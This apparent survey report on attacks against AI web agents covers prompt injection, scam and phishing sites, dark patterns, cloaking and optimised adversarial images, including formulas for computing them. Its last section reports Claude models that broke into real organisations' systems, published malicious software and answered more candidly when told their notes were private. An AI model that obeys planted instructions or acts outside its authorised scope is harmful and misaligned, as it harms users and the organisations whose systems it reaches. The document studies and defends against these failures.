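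In 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs attacked Comet by planting instructions in a meeting invitation (*PerplexedBrowser*). When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it also browsed the folders on the user's computer, opened sensitive files and leaked their contents. In a second report, Zenity Labs used the same approach to reach passwords in the user's 1Password vault, which required the 1Password extension to be installed and unlocked. Zenity Labs calls these attacks "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to open a suspicious link, although they do have to ask Comet to deal with the invitation.

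The Hacker News reports that Perplexity has since addressed both problems. The Decoder adds that users have to switch on some of the fixes, which leaves the default settings vulnerable. All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the reports identifies a real victim.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Two large surveys in 2026 looked for attacks outside the laboratory. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google looked for phrases typical of attacks, used its Gemini model to classify the matches, then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

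Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, promote their businesses or keep agents away. One tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the user's files, but most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individuals. It saw few signs of the advanced methods that researchers had already published.

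The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, the kind of site where Brave planted its comment.

In March 2026, Unit 42 reported on planted instructions found in its own security data and described 12 cases in detail. One page contained an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. Across detections, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). In 37.8% of detections, the text was in plain view, sometimes in a footer that few people read. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections, and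 some of the smaller shares differ between its text and charts.

Neither survey documents a proven loss. Unit 42 says attackers are actively using the technique, but it knows of no confirmed case in which planted text fooled an advertising checker in real use. Its evidence shows that people are planting harmful instructions but not whether agents obey them, because a search of web pages can find the text but not what an agent did after reading it. A user who loses money this way may not know why, and the evidence would be in the records of the agent's developer or the bank.

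## Pages that deceive an agent without giving it orders

Suppose the shop selling the water filter is a fake. Its pages contain only a photograph, a price of $19 and a "Place order" button, with no hidden comments or text written for AI agents. The agent finds the filter, enters the user's card details and places the order, as the user asked, and the money goes to a criminal. Unlike an agent diverted by a planted instruction, this one does harm by completing its task.

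Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate access to something, such as the user's card, on the outsider's behalf. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a form that secretly sends the user's data or money to an attacker, and a "Save draft" button that carries out a transfer. The information on a page can mislead an agent too. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks that are identical except that one contains a misleading chart.

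*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that research on AI browsers has focused on planted instructions and overlooked the tricks that criminals already use on people. Its researchers listed 20 attacks of both types, built 18 of them and tried 14 on four major models. The attacks worked across the models, and ten older web threats reappeared, often in more harmful forms. The tests show that the old tricks can work on agents, but they don't establish how often.

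### Why filters for commands miss these pages

A filter against planted instructions scans for text meant to direct the agent, such as a demand to ignore the user. A fake shop may contain no such text, and its "Enter your card number" prompt also appears on genuine checkout pages. The shop is dangerous because of who runs it, which the agent may be unable to tell from the page.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, measured how much the attacker's wording contributes to the deception. They built 187 tasks with deceptive design, such as pop-ups, preselected options and unnecessary form fields. Some versions had no persuasive text. When it read pages as text, Browser Use, an open-source agent, took the unsafe action in 41.3% of the tasks without persuasive text and 36.3% of the tasks with it. In one case, an agent choosing a course came across a field for a credit card number,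 which the course didn't require. An agent may treat such a field as part of the form and fill it in.

One possible reason, based on the agents' logs, is that phrases such as "official update download" sometimes alert the model to an attack, whereas an ordinary form field doesn't.

### Fake shops and phishing pages

In 2025, the security vendor Guardio tested Perplexity's Comet browser on scams designed for people (*Scamlexity*). Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Guardio used AI to build a fake Walmart site and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Comet completed the purchase despite the site's odd logo and wrong web address. It also followed a link in a fake Wells Fargo email and entered a username and password on a real phishing page.

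iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* adds that the email came from a Protonmail account, and that the fake shop did not fool Comet every time. When iTnews tried a purchase itself, Comet filled the basket but refused to check out.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on their own computers, because scam sites disappear quickly and an agent using a live one could send criminals real money. They also built 53 legitimate sites for comparison. An agent can reach a scam site through an ordinary search. In one of the paper's examples, a 2026 Google advertisement for a television on wheels led to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket ALDI.

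Every rebuilt site shows a warning sign before the agent commits. A rental listing, for example, states that the $150 deposit goes to a private owner and won't count towards the rent. About half of the original pages already contained at least part of such a sign, and the researchers added one to the rest. These signs make the test easier than detecting some real frauds, where nothing looks wrong until the goods fail to arrive.

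The six models took the harmful step in 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of runs, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 18%. Most of the six are their makers' cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better. The agents made payments more often than they handed over passwords or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so an inability to use checkout pages doesn't explain the low rates of harm.

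The same models recognised 88% to 100% of the scams when the researchers asked only whether a site was legitimate. DeepSeek's model recognised 98%, but had fallen for 35% while working on a task. In some runs, an agent remarked on suspicious terms and accepted them anyway, as though the user's request had authorised anything the site required.

The harness could ask that question before every payment, but DeepSeek's model also called 6% of the legitimate sites scams. If one shop in 1,000 were fraudulent, checking all 1,000 would produce about 60 false alarms and one correct warning, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 raised no false alarms, but the test included only 53 legitimate sites, so their actual false-alarm rates could be as high as 5.5%. Adding a one-sentence warning to the agent's instructions reduced successful scams, but the agents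 then completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites.

*LoginTrap* (2026) describes phishing pages that copy ordinary pages and add a pop-up presenting login as necessary to continue. Many websites require a login, so the attacker can use these pages without knowing the user's task or which model the agent uses.

### Revising a scam until the agent complies

Guardio used Comet's own commentary to improve a phishing page, in an experiment that The Hacker News reported in March 2026. While Comet works, its extension in the user's browser exchanges messages with Perplexity's servers. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* explains how the researchers intercepted these messages on their own machine. The messages contained the agent's screenshots, planned actions and reasons for finding a page suspicious, in more detail than the user sees.

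The test used a common refund scam. The user has received a message from a pet shop and asks Comet to log in and submit a refund form. A second AI system read Comet's objections, rewrote the page to answer them, and tried again with the same request:

1. The first page was deliberately crude, and Comet warned of phishing after one screenshot. The system improved the design and removed a banner assuring visitors that their information was safe.
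2. Comet's next warning was calmer and more specific. It objected to generic details and a login form typical of phishing, so the system added a personal greeting and more signs of a real business.
3. Comet now read the page's structure as well as its screenshot, and still listed several concerns. The system removed an urgent notice about a login from a new device.
4. Comet entered the user's credentials and reported that it had submitted the refund form. No such form existed.

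The whole process took less than four minutes. Some changes removed tactics that work well on people, such as the urgent security notice, because those tactics made Comet more suspicious.

A scam aimed at people has to work on many different personalities, and most people will ignore it. If a page fools one visitor in 100, the other 99 have a chance to report it. Comet's users all rely on the same software, which the attacker can also install, so the attacker can test a page privately and release it only once it works. If it succeeds in nine out of ten trials, the attacker can expect a similar rate among users who make the same request.

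However, real users word their requests differently, and an update to the model could stop the page from working on any of them. Guardio tested one scam with one fixed request and doesn't report how often the final page worked in repeated runs. The request also told Comet to log in, which made the harmful step part of the task.

Guardio recommends that agents stop without explaining why. This would slow an attacker down, but the attacker could still tell from a refusal that a version of their page had failed, and honest users would lose a useful explanation.

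### Dark patterns

Legitimate businesses also use designs known as dark patterns to steer visitors towards choices the visitors don't want. One example is a pre-ticked box that turns the purchase of one water filter into a monthly subscription. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task contained a dark pattern that a careful user could avoid.

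On the generated sites, the six agents fell for the dark pattern in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31.0% for people. On the copies of real sites, they did so in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts, compared with 33.4% for people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, the agents completed nearly every task and never produced the unwanted result.

The table shows how often each type worked on the generated sites:

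| Dark pattern | People | GPT-5 | o3 with Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as an extra item in the basket | 54.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Urgency, such as a false countdown | 22.7% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Misdirection, such as a confusing question | 23.3% | 50.9% | 56.3% |
| Social proof, such as invented popularity | 17.7% | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| Obstruction, such as a difficult cancellation | 44.0% | 95.9% | 85.7% |
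| Forced action, such as an unnecessary account | 33.8% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

People missed extra items in the basket about as often as the agents did, but were much better at discounting claims that a product was popular.

*SusBench* (2025) found almost no difference between agents and people. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of dark patterns, while five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The human results are nearly the same in both studies, so the difference is in the agents' results. Cuvin and colleagues built the generated sites by having an agent attempt each task and using its results to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. This would favour designs that defeat agents, but it can't explain the results on real sites. The agents' software may also have contributed to the difference. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the generated patterns with a simple harness, but for only 31.7% of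 those in SusBench when it ran in Browser Use.

Warnings helped in Cuvin and colleagues' tests. Four agents completed an average of 23.4% of tasks without warnings, 42.6% when given definitions and examples of dark patterns, and 58.3% when a second model pointed out suspicious elements. But an agent can still fall for a trick it recognises. One site asked whether the user would "oppose not allowing" it to pass personal data to other companies. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive and decided against sharing, but then chose "Yes", which allowed the site to share the data.

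### Whether stronger models resist better

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Dark patterns worked on the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL in 38.5% of attempts and on the largest in 73.7%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the dark patterns' success rate against it from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone. Gemini dismissed this as marketing when it reasoned little, but when it reasoned more, it closed the pop-up, later treated it as evidence that the product was good, and bought the air fryer.

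But as with planted instructions, the weaker agents may seem resistant partly because they are less competent. At its shortest reasoning setting, Gemini reached the user's goal in only 16.4% of attempts, so in at least 46% it neither reached the goal nor fell for the pattern.

*Harness Matters* avoids this problem by leaving out attacks that failed on tasks the agent couldn't complete even on an honest page. Its attack success rates, as a share of the remaining attacked tasks, average the results from six harnesses:

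| Model | Planted instructions | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.0% | 22.6% |

Each company's newer models resisted deceptive design better than its oldest model in the table, but did not resist planted instructions any better. This is better evidence than the Qwen comparison, though it covers only two companies and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. The harness mattered at least as much. Across seven models, deceptive design succeeded in 23.0% of tasks with Agent-E and 54.4% with SeeAct.

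### Showing agents a different page

A website can also show an agent something that people never see, a practice known as cloaking. When a browser opens a page, it reveals details such as its version, screen size and network address. Together these form a fingerprint that the server can use to choose which page to send.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six web agents visit test sites and trained a program to recognise their fingerprints. Using all the available details, the program told agents from people and from each other with 99.3% accuracy. ChatGPT Agent was especially easy to spot because it always had a 1280 by 960 screen and identified itself in its requests. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to distinguish. The human visits came from the researchers' own machines, so accuracy would probably be lower on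 the public web, where browsers are more varied.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) demonstrates how an attacker could use this. People who opened Zychlinski's page saw normal technical documentation, but an agent received a different page, which required it to prove its identity with a secret key from the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor handed over the key with each of the three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That page gave the agent an order, but a cloaked page could instead show a false price or a fake login form.

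Users can't detect cloaking by opening the page themselves, because they get the harmless version, and a security scanner may get it too. Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with people, but Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" modes often made agents easier to detect. One agent identified itself as an older browser than the one it was using, and the mismatch made it detectable.

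### False framings

An attacker can also mislead an agent about the kind of situation it is in. In June 2026, Roy Paz of the security vendor LayerX published a demonstration called BioShocking, after a video game whose main character lives in a false reality. The user asks an AI browser to solve a puzzle on a malicious page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learns that normal rules don't apply. The next step sends the agent to the user's private code repository at work, where it is already logged in, to copy a set of login credentials.

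All six products that LayerX tested, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, gave the credentials to the attacker. The page does give instructions, but they look like moves in a game that the user asked the agent to win, so a filter that checks for departures from the user's task could miss them.

It isn't clear how much the false framing contributed, because LayerX doesn't report testing the same agents on the copying step without the puzzle. Some might have complied anyway. LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before reading data from a logged-in account, which would interrupt the attack regardless of the page's framing. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed and Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. The makers of the other three browsers did not respond.

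## Images altered to steer an agent

The attacks in the last two sections mostly rely on something a person could read or recognise, such as an instruction, a fake login form or a pre-ticked box. An attacker can also use an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an image's pixels, computed by optimisation, that makes a model respond as the attacker wants. For example, a shopper looking at an altered product picture still sees a water filter, but an agent's model becomes far more likely to click on it, even when another product suits the user better.

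### How an attacker computes the change

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255. A model calculates its answer from these numbers using its weights, the values it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can work out how a slight change to each colour value would affect the probability of a particular answer. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train a model, holding the images fixed and adjusting the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

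minimise over δ: L(f(x + δ, q), y*)

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and δᵢ = 0 outside the region R

- x is the original screenshot, as a list of colour values.
- δ is the change the attacker adds, and δᵢ is the change to colour value number i.
- q is everything else the model receives, such as the user's request and the record of earlier actions.
- f is the model, which gives a probability to each possible output.
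- y* is the action the attacker wants, such as "click on item C".
- L is the loss, which is smaller the more probable the model makes y*. Attackers usually use −log P(y*), where P(y*) is that probability.
- ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value, and R is the part of the screen the attacker controls.

The loss is about 4.6 if the model gives the attacker's action a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 90%. A common limit on the change to each colour value is ε = 16/255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136.

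The attacker starts with the unaltered image, calculates which way to nudge each colour value, makes a small adjustment, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Repeating this thousands of times lowers the loss. Small changes are enough because a picture 300 pixels square has 270,000 colour values, and the attacker can push each one in whichever direction helps.

### Why web pages are harder to attack than single pictures

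An attacker who sends an altered picture straight to a model controls everything the model receives. When the picture is on a shop's web page, the screen's colour settings and the harness's resizing change its pixels before they reach the model. The shop may also move the product to another row or surround it with different competing products, and the user's request may differ.

The output the attacker needs can change too, because many agents label the items on a page and have the model answer with a label. If the attacker's product is item C today and item A tomorrow, a picture that always makes the model answer "C" will sometimes lead the agent to choose a competitor's product.

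Attackers deal with this by averaging the loss over many possible versions of the page:

minimise over δ: (1/N) × Σ L(f(rₖ(x + δ), qₖ), yₖ*), summed over k = 1 to N

Here x is the attacker's own picture, N is the number of sample pages, and rₖ(x + δ) is the screenshot of sample page k with the altered picture in it. For that page, qₖ contains the request and item labels, and yₖ* is the action that selects the attacker's item. The limit ε still applies. A change that lowers the average has to work on most of the sample pages, so it is more likely to work on a page the attacker has never seen.

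### Early attacks on web agents

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on test copies of a shop, a classified-advertising site and a forum. The attacker is an ordinary user, such as a seller, who can alter one picture covering less than 5% of the page. The attacker's goals include making the agent misreport a product's colour or add the attacker's product to the basket.

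The most successful attack exploited a separate open model that the agent used to caption images. The attackers had that model's weights and used them to alter an image so that its caption contained their instruction. This succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V and 31% with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attackers had to compute the alteration on other, open models, and success fell to 19%. With no captions, it fell to 10%.

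Adding a second model to review the agent's work helped only if the attack didn't reach the reviewer. It cut the 31% rate to 25% when the reviewer received a clean caption, but raised it to 36% when the reviewer received the altered one.

WebInject, which Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025) first published as *EnvInjection*, gives the attacker much more control. The attacker owns the page, adds code that changes pixels across it, and has the model's weights. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the screen's colour conversion so that they could calculate the effect of each pixel change.

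The attack made five open models click an exact point on the screen in 96% to 98% of tests. Image changes computed without allowing for the colour conversion never worked. Wang and colleagues did not test closed commercial models. Evtimov and colleagues' objection to attacks that need control of the whole page also applies to this attack.

### WebMirage: one picture among many

In WebMirage, the attacker controls only one picture, such as a product photo or a tutor's portrait. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the agent's code and the model's weights while preparing the picture, but can't change the picture, the page or the request afterwards.

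The researchers identify where on a page the picture could appear, such as the positions in a grid of products. They generate versions of the page with the picture in different places and with different neighbours, rebuilding the item labels each time, and average the loss across these versions. They also trace the agent's code to find which words in the model's answer determine the click, and optimise the picture for only those words. This cut the text they had to control from an average of 88 tokens (words or parts of words) to 9.5, and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

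The researchers tested agents on 2,250 tasks, using a test shop and 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb. The agents ran on six open models, including LLaVA-1.6-34B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser and uploaded nothing to the public sites. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item before the attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

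The average success rate was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack tested. With the agent SeeAct, 86.9% of tasks ended in the outcome the attacker wanted, such as a purchase or booking. These figures come from page arrangements that were used to prepare the picture. On new arrangements, success fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for shops, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5 to 8 for home services.

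The picture's size matters more. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when the picture filled 10% of the screen and 62.8% when it filled 2%. Halving the usual limit on colour changes to 8/255 reduced success on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 73.2%.

Simple ways of cleaning up the pictures did little to stop the attack. Compressing every product picture as a JPEG still left it working 75.2% of the time. Replacing the item labels with random codes at each step cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%. But even without an attack, the agents then completed only 15.9% of those tasks, because the small models could not handle the unfamiliar codes.

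### MIRAGE: an altered advertisement

In *MIRAGE: Stealthy Visual Prompt Injection for Vulnerability Detection in Web Agents*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider an advertiser who has access to the model's weights and controls a region about 300 pixels square on an otherwise trustworthy page. Their attack shares only its name with the phone study described earlier.

The method uses an image generator to redraw the advertisement, steering each stage of the drawing towards a picture that triggers the chosen action. It then slightly changes the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice. One picture takes about an hour to compute.

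The tests used 163 tasks with saved screenshots from 137 websites. The agent SeeAct first describes its next action in words, then matches the description to an element on the page. With four open models, the attack controlled the description in 95.0% to 98.3% of tasks, and both the description and the matched element in 70.2% to 97.2%. The attack also succeeded in 98.5% of tasks against another agent, OpenClaw, running Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

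These rates are as high as WebMirage's, but the attacker had an easier task. The researchers computed each picture for one known screenshot and one known request, and the attacks succeeded less often when the screen resolution changed. A real advertiser wouldn't know what each user had asked for or what else was on the page.

### AgentHijack: from words to damage

The visual patch attack called AgentHijack aims for more than a misplaced click. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack: Visual Patch Attacks on Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, tried to make agents run harmful commands on the user's computer. (The common-corruptions benchmark described earlier comes from a different paper called *AgentHijack*.)

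The user asks the agent for something harmless, such as recording which version of Python is installed. During the task, the agent visits a technical page with a 700-by-500-pixel image altered to make the agent open a terminal and type a command that copies a private key, edits a settings file or stops a service. The researchers combined 15 such goals with two web pages and four user tasks, and ran all 120 combinations on each of five open models. They altered the image separately for each model, using that model's weights.

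They measured success at three points:

- **Target text.** The model's output contains the full command.
- **Parsed action.** The agent's software recognises the output as the intended action.
- **Real effect.** A check of the computer afterwards finds the damage, such as a copied key.

| Model | Target text | Parsed action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
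| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time but never did any damage. It often clicked in the wrong place or drifted from the attacker's task. Other models wrapped the command in explanations that the software couldn't parse, kept inspecting the page, or typed into the wrong window. The browser also caused some of the failures by slightly altering the patch when it drew the live page. Judging the attacks by model output alone would have given a success rate four times too high.

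The patch also depended on its position. In a separate test, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. The researchers had trained it for a fixed position, whereas WebMirage's pictures still worked when moved because the attackers had averaged over many positions. When an attack worked, the agent sometimes went back and finished the user's task, which would leave the user with little reason to suspect anything.

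### Whether these attacks work on commercial models

The high success rates above all come from attacks on open models whose weights the attacker had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main commercial models secret, so an attacker has to compute the change to the image on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one.

Image changes that force a specific action transfer poorly to unrelated models. Dai and colleagues computed their images on the open model LLaVA and tested them on two commercial models, where the attack succeeded in 8.4% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 13.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. WebMirage's images worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the model they were made for, but only 5% to 24% on unrelated open models.

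Making a model misread what a picture shows is much easier. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used CLIP, a family of open models that convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Similar content produces similar lists. They altered one picture until its list resembled that of another picture. Many models interpret pictures in similar ways, so the same change can mislead a model the attacker has never accessed.

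In one test, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all recommended a $440 Casio watch over a $50 one. After researchers altered the $50 watch's photo to resemble a Rolex, all six recommended that watch instead. When the researchers showed OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, a screenshot of Amazon search results with one product photo replaced by an altered picture of a candy watch, Atlas recommended the candy watch. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. But it shows that a dishonest seller may not need to force an agent to click on a product, because an agent that mistakes a cheap product for an expensive one may choose it while trying to serve the user.

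Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that attempts to change what a model sees in a picture had success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Averaging can also help an alteration work on models other than those used to compute it. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) computed each alteration on several open models at once while varying the brightness and colour balance, and outperformed earlier attacks on commercial models. Both papers measure how models interpret pictures, not what agents then do.

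### How visible the changes are

People can sometimes see these changes, although researchers often call them imperceptible. Zhang and colleagues found that even small changes can leave visible traces in high-resolution pictures. Pictures with prominent text are harder to disguise, because the model can still read the words. To make models mistake one medicine for another, the researchers had to raise the limit on how much each pixel could change from 8/255 to 32/255.

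Dai and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their attack and one with an older attack that used pop-ups or full-screen noise, and asked which looked malicious. People picked the new attack in 22 of 300 comparisons, so it is less conspicuous than the older ones. The study doesn't show that people would overlook it, because participants never compared it with an untouched page. The researchers acknowledge that it can stand out against a plain, light background.

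As with planted text, the user may never look at the page. Someone who does notice the speckles may take them for poor compression. Wu and colleagues point out that the attacker can therefore blame compression, an excuse that a written instruction would not offer.

### Why planted text is often easier

Written instructions require neither model weights nor an hour of computation. They still work after the page moves or resizes them, and an attacker can reword them in seconds if they fail. In VisualWebArena-Adv, planted text succeeded in 40% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 10% for a picture aimed directly at the same model. In tests by Dai and colleagues, simple written instructions succeeded in 13.5% of tasks with GPT-5.4, compared with 8.4% for the altered advertisement. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, text and picture were about equal, at 12.3% for the better of two written attacks and 13.2% for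 the picture.

An altered picture is more useful to an attacker when a site accepts photos but filters text, or when the agent runs on an open model. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and the most successful attacks need that access. In the WebMirage tests, which all used open models, written instructions succeeded less than 10% of the time.

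## Mistaking a real system for a test

Sometimes an agent reads a page accurately but is wrong about whether the page belongs to a real system. In the water-filter example, an agent that mistakes the shop for a test copy may place an order to see what happens, and the shop then charges the user's card.

### How an agent judges whether a system is real

Developers train and test agents on copies of shops, email programs and company networks. A good copy can look exactly like the original, so to tell them apart, the agent has to use both its instructions and clues such as security certificates, dates, response times and company names.

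Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how an instruction can outweigh these clues:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is real than if it is simulated. Suppose the instructions say there is no internet access, so the agent puts the odds that a website is real at 1 to 1,000. A clue that is ten times as likely on a real site as on a copy raises the odds to 1 to 100. After three such clues, if independent, the odds are even.

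But if the agent assumes that a simulation would reproduce every detail, it will judge each clue about equally likely whether the system is real or simulated. The likelihood ratio then stays close to 1, so ordinary evidence never changes the agent's mind.

Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. In one such task, Claude Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card without clear permission, reasoning, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Models also recognise many safety tests. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, quoted by Willison, Claude Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested when researchers gave it scenarios designed to tempt it into crimes such as blackmail.

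### Four attacks on real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its explanation of the first three.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find secret information (the "flag") on a machine set up for the purpose. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. The models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, because the tests were meant to measure their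 full abilities.

| Model | What it concluded | When it recognised a real target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Suspected it at action 81, dismissed it at action 82 | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica | Action 1,238 of about 1,330 | Stopped the attack |
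| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company was part of the exercise | Within a few actions of finding it, in the run studied most closely | Continued until the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside machines were part of the exercise | Never, though it briefly raised the possibility | Continued until it had used up its token budget |

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. When it encountered PyPI's bot protection, it remarked that this looked like the real internet. It then reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack, but decided that the site was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, it did not recognise the organisations behind the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the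 site was staged. A model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so the correct date can seem to be in the future.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

The internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It then tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real. A certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model decided that everything was a replica, assumed neighbouring computers were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company.

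Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against a fictional company when it came across a real one with nearly the same name. It noted that the website was real and had 433 real users, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. It then downloaded user data and deleted an account.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it eventually broke into someone else's machine.

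### Honest mistake, biased reasoning or recklessness

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as honest mistakes. The agent's instructions were false, and an agent in a capture-the-flag exercise is supposed to attack something. Such exercises also include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the agent has left the test.

Some later experiments support this explanation. Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with changes to what the models saw. When Mythos 5's results included an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A model indifferent to whether its targets were real would have had little reason to stop using that route. When the internal model was allowed to give up without a penalty, it did so in every replay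 within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

By September, however, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. To test for bias, researchers showed the results from Mythos 5's run to fresh copies of the same model, one result at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. For the internal model, in the period when it was testing the internet, the figures were 66% and 31%.

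This comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context, which included the false statement about internet access. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should interpret the same clue differently. The copies were also answering a direct question, whereas the original model commented only when it chose to.

Mythos 5's answers changed during the run in a way that is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them.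 It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

Recklessness is a different fault, in which an agent accepts that a target may be real and goes ahead anyway. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". This suggests that a false belief was not the only problem, since weakening it did not make the model less likely to act.

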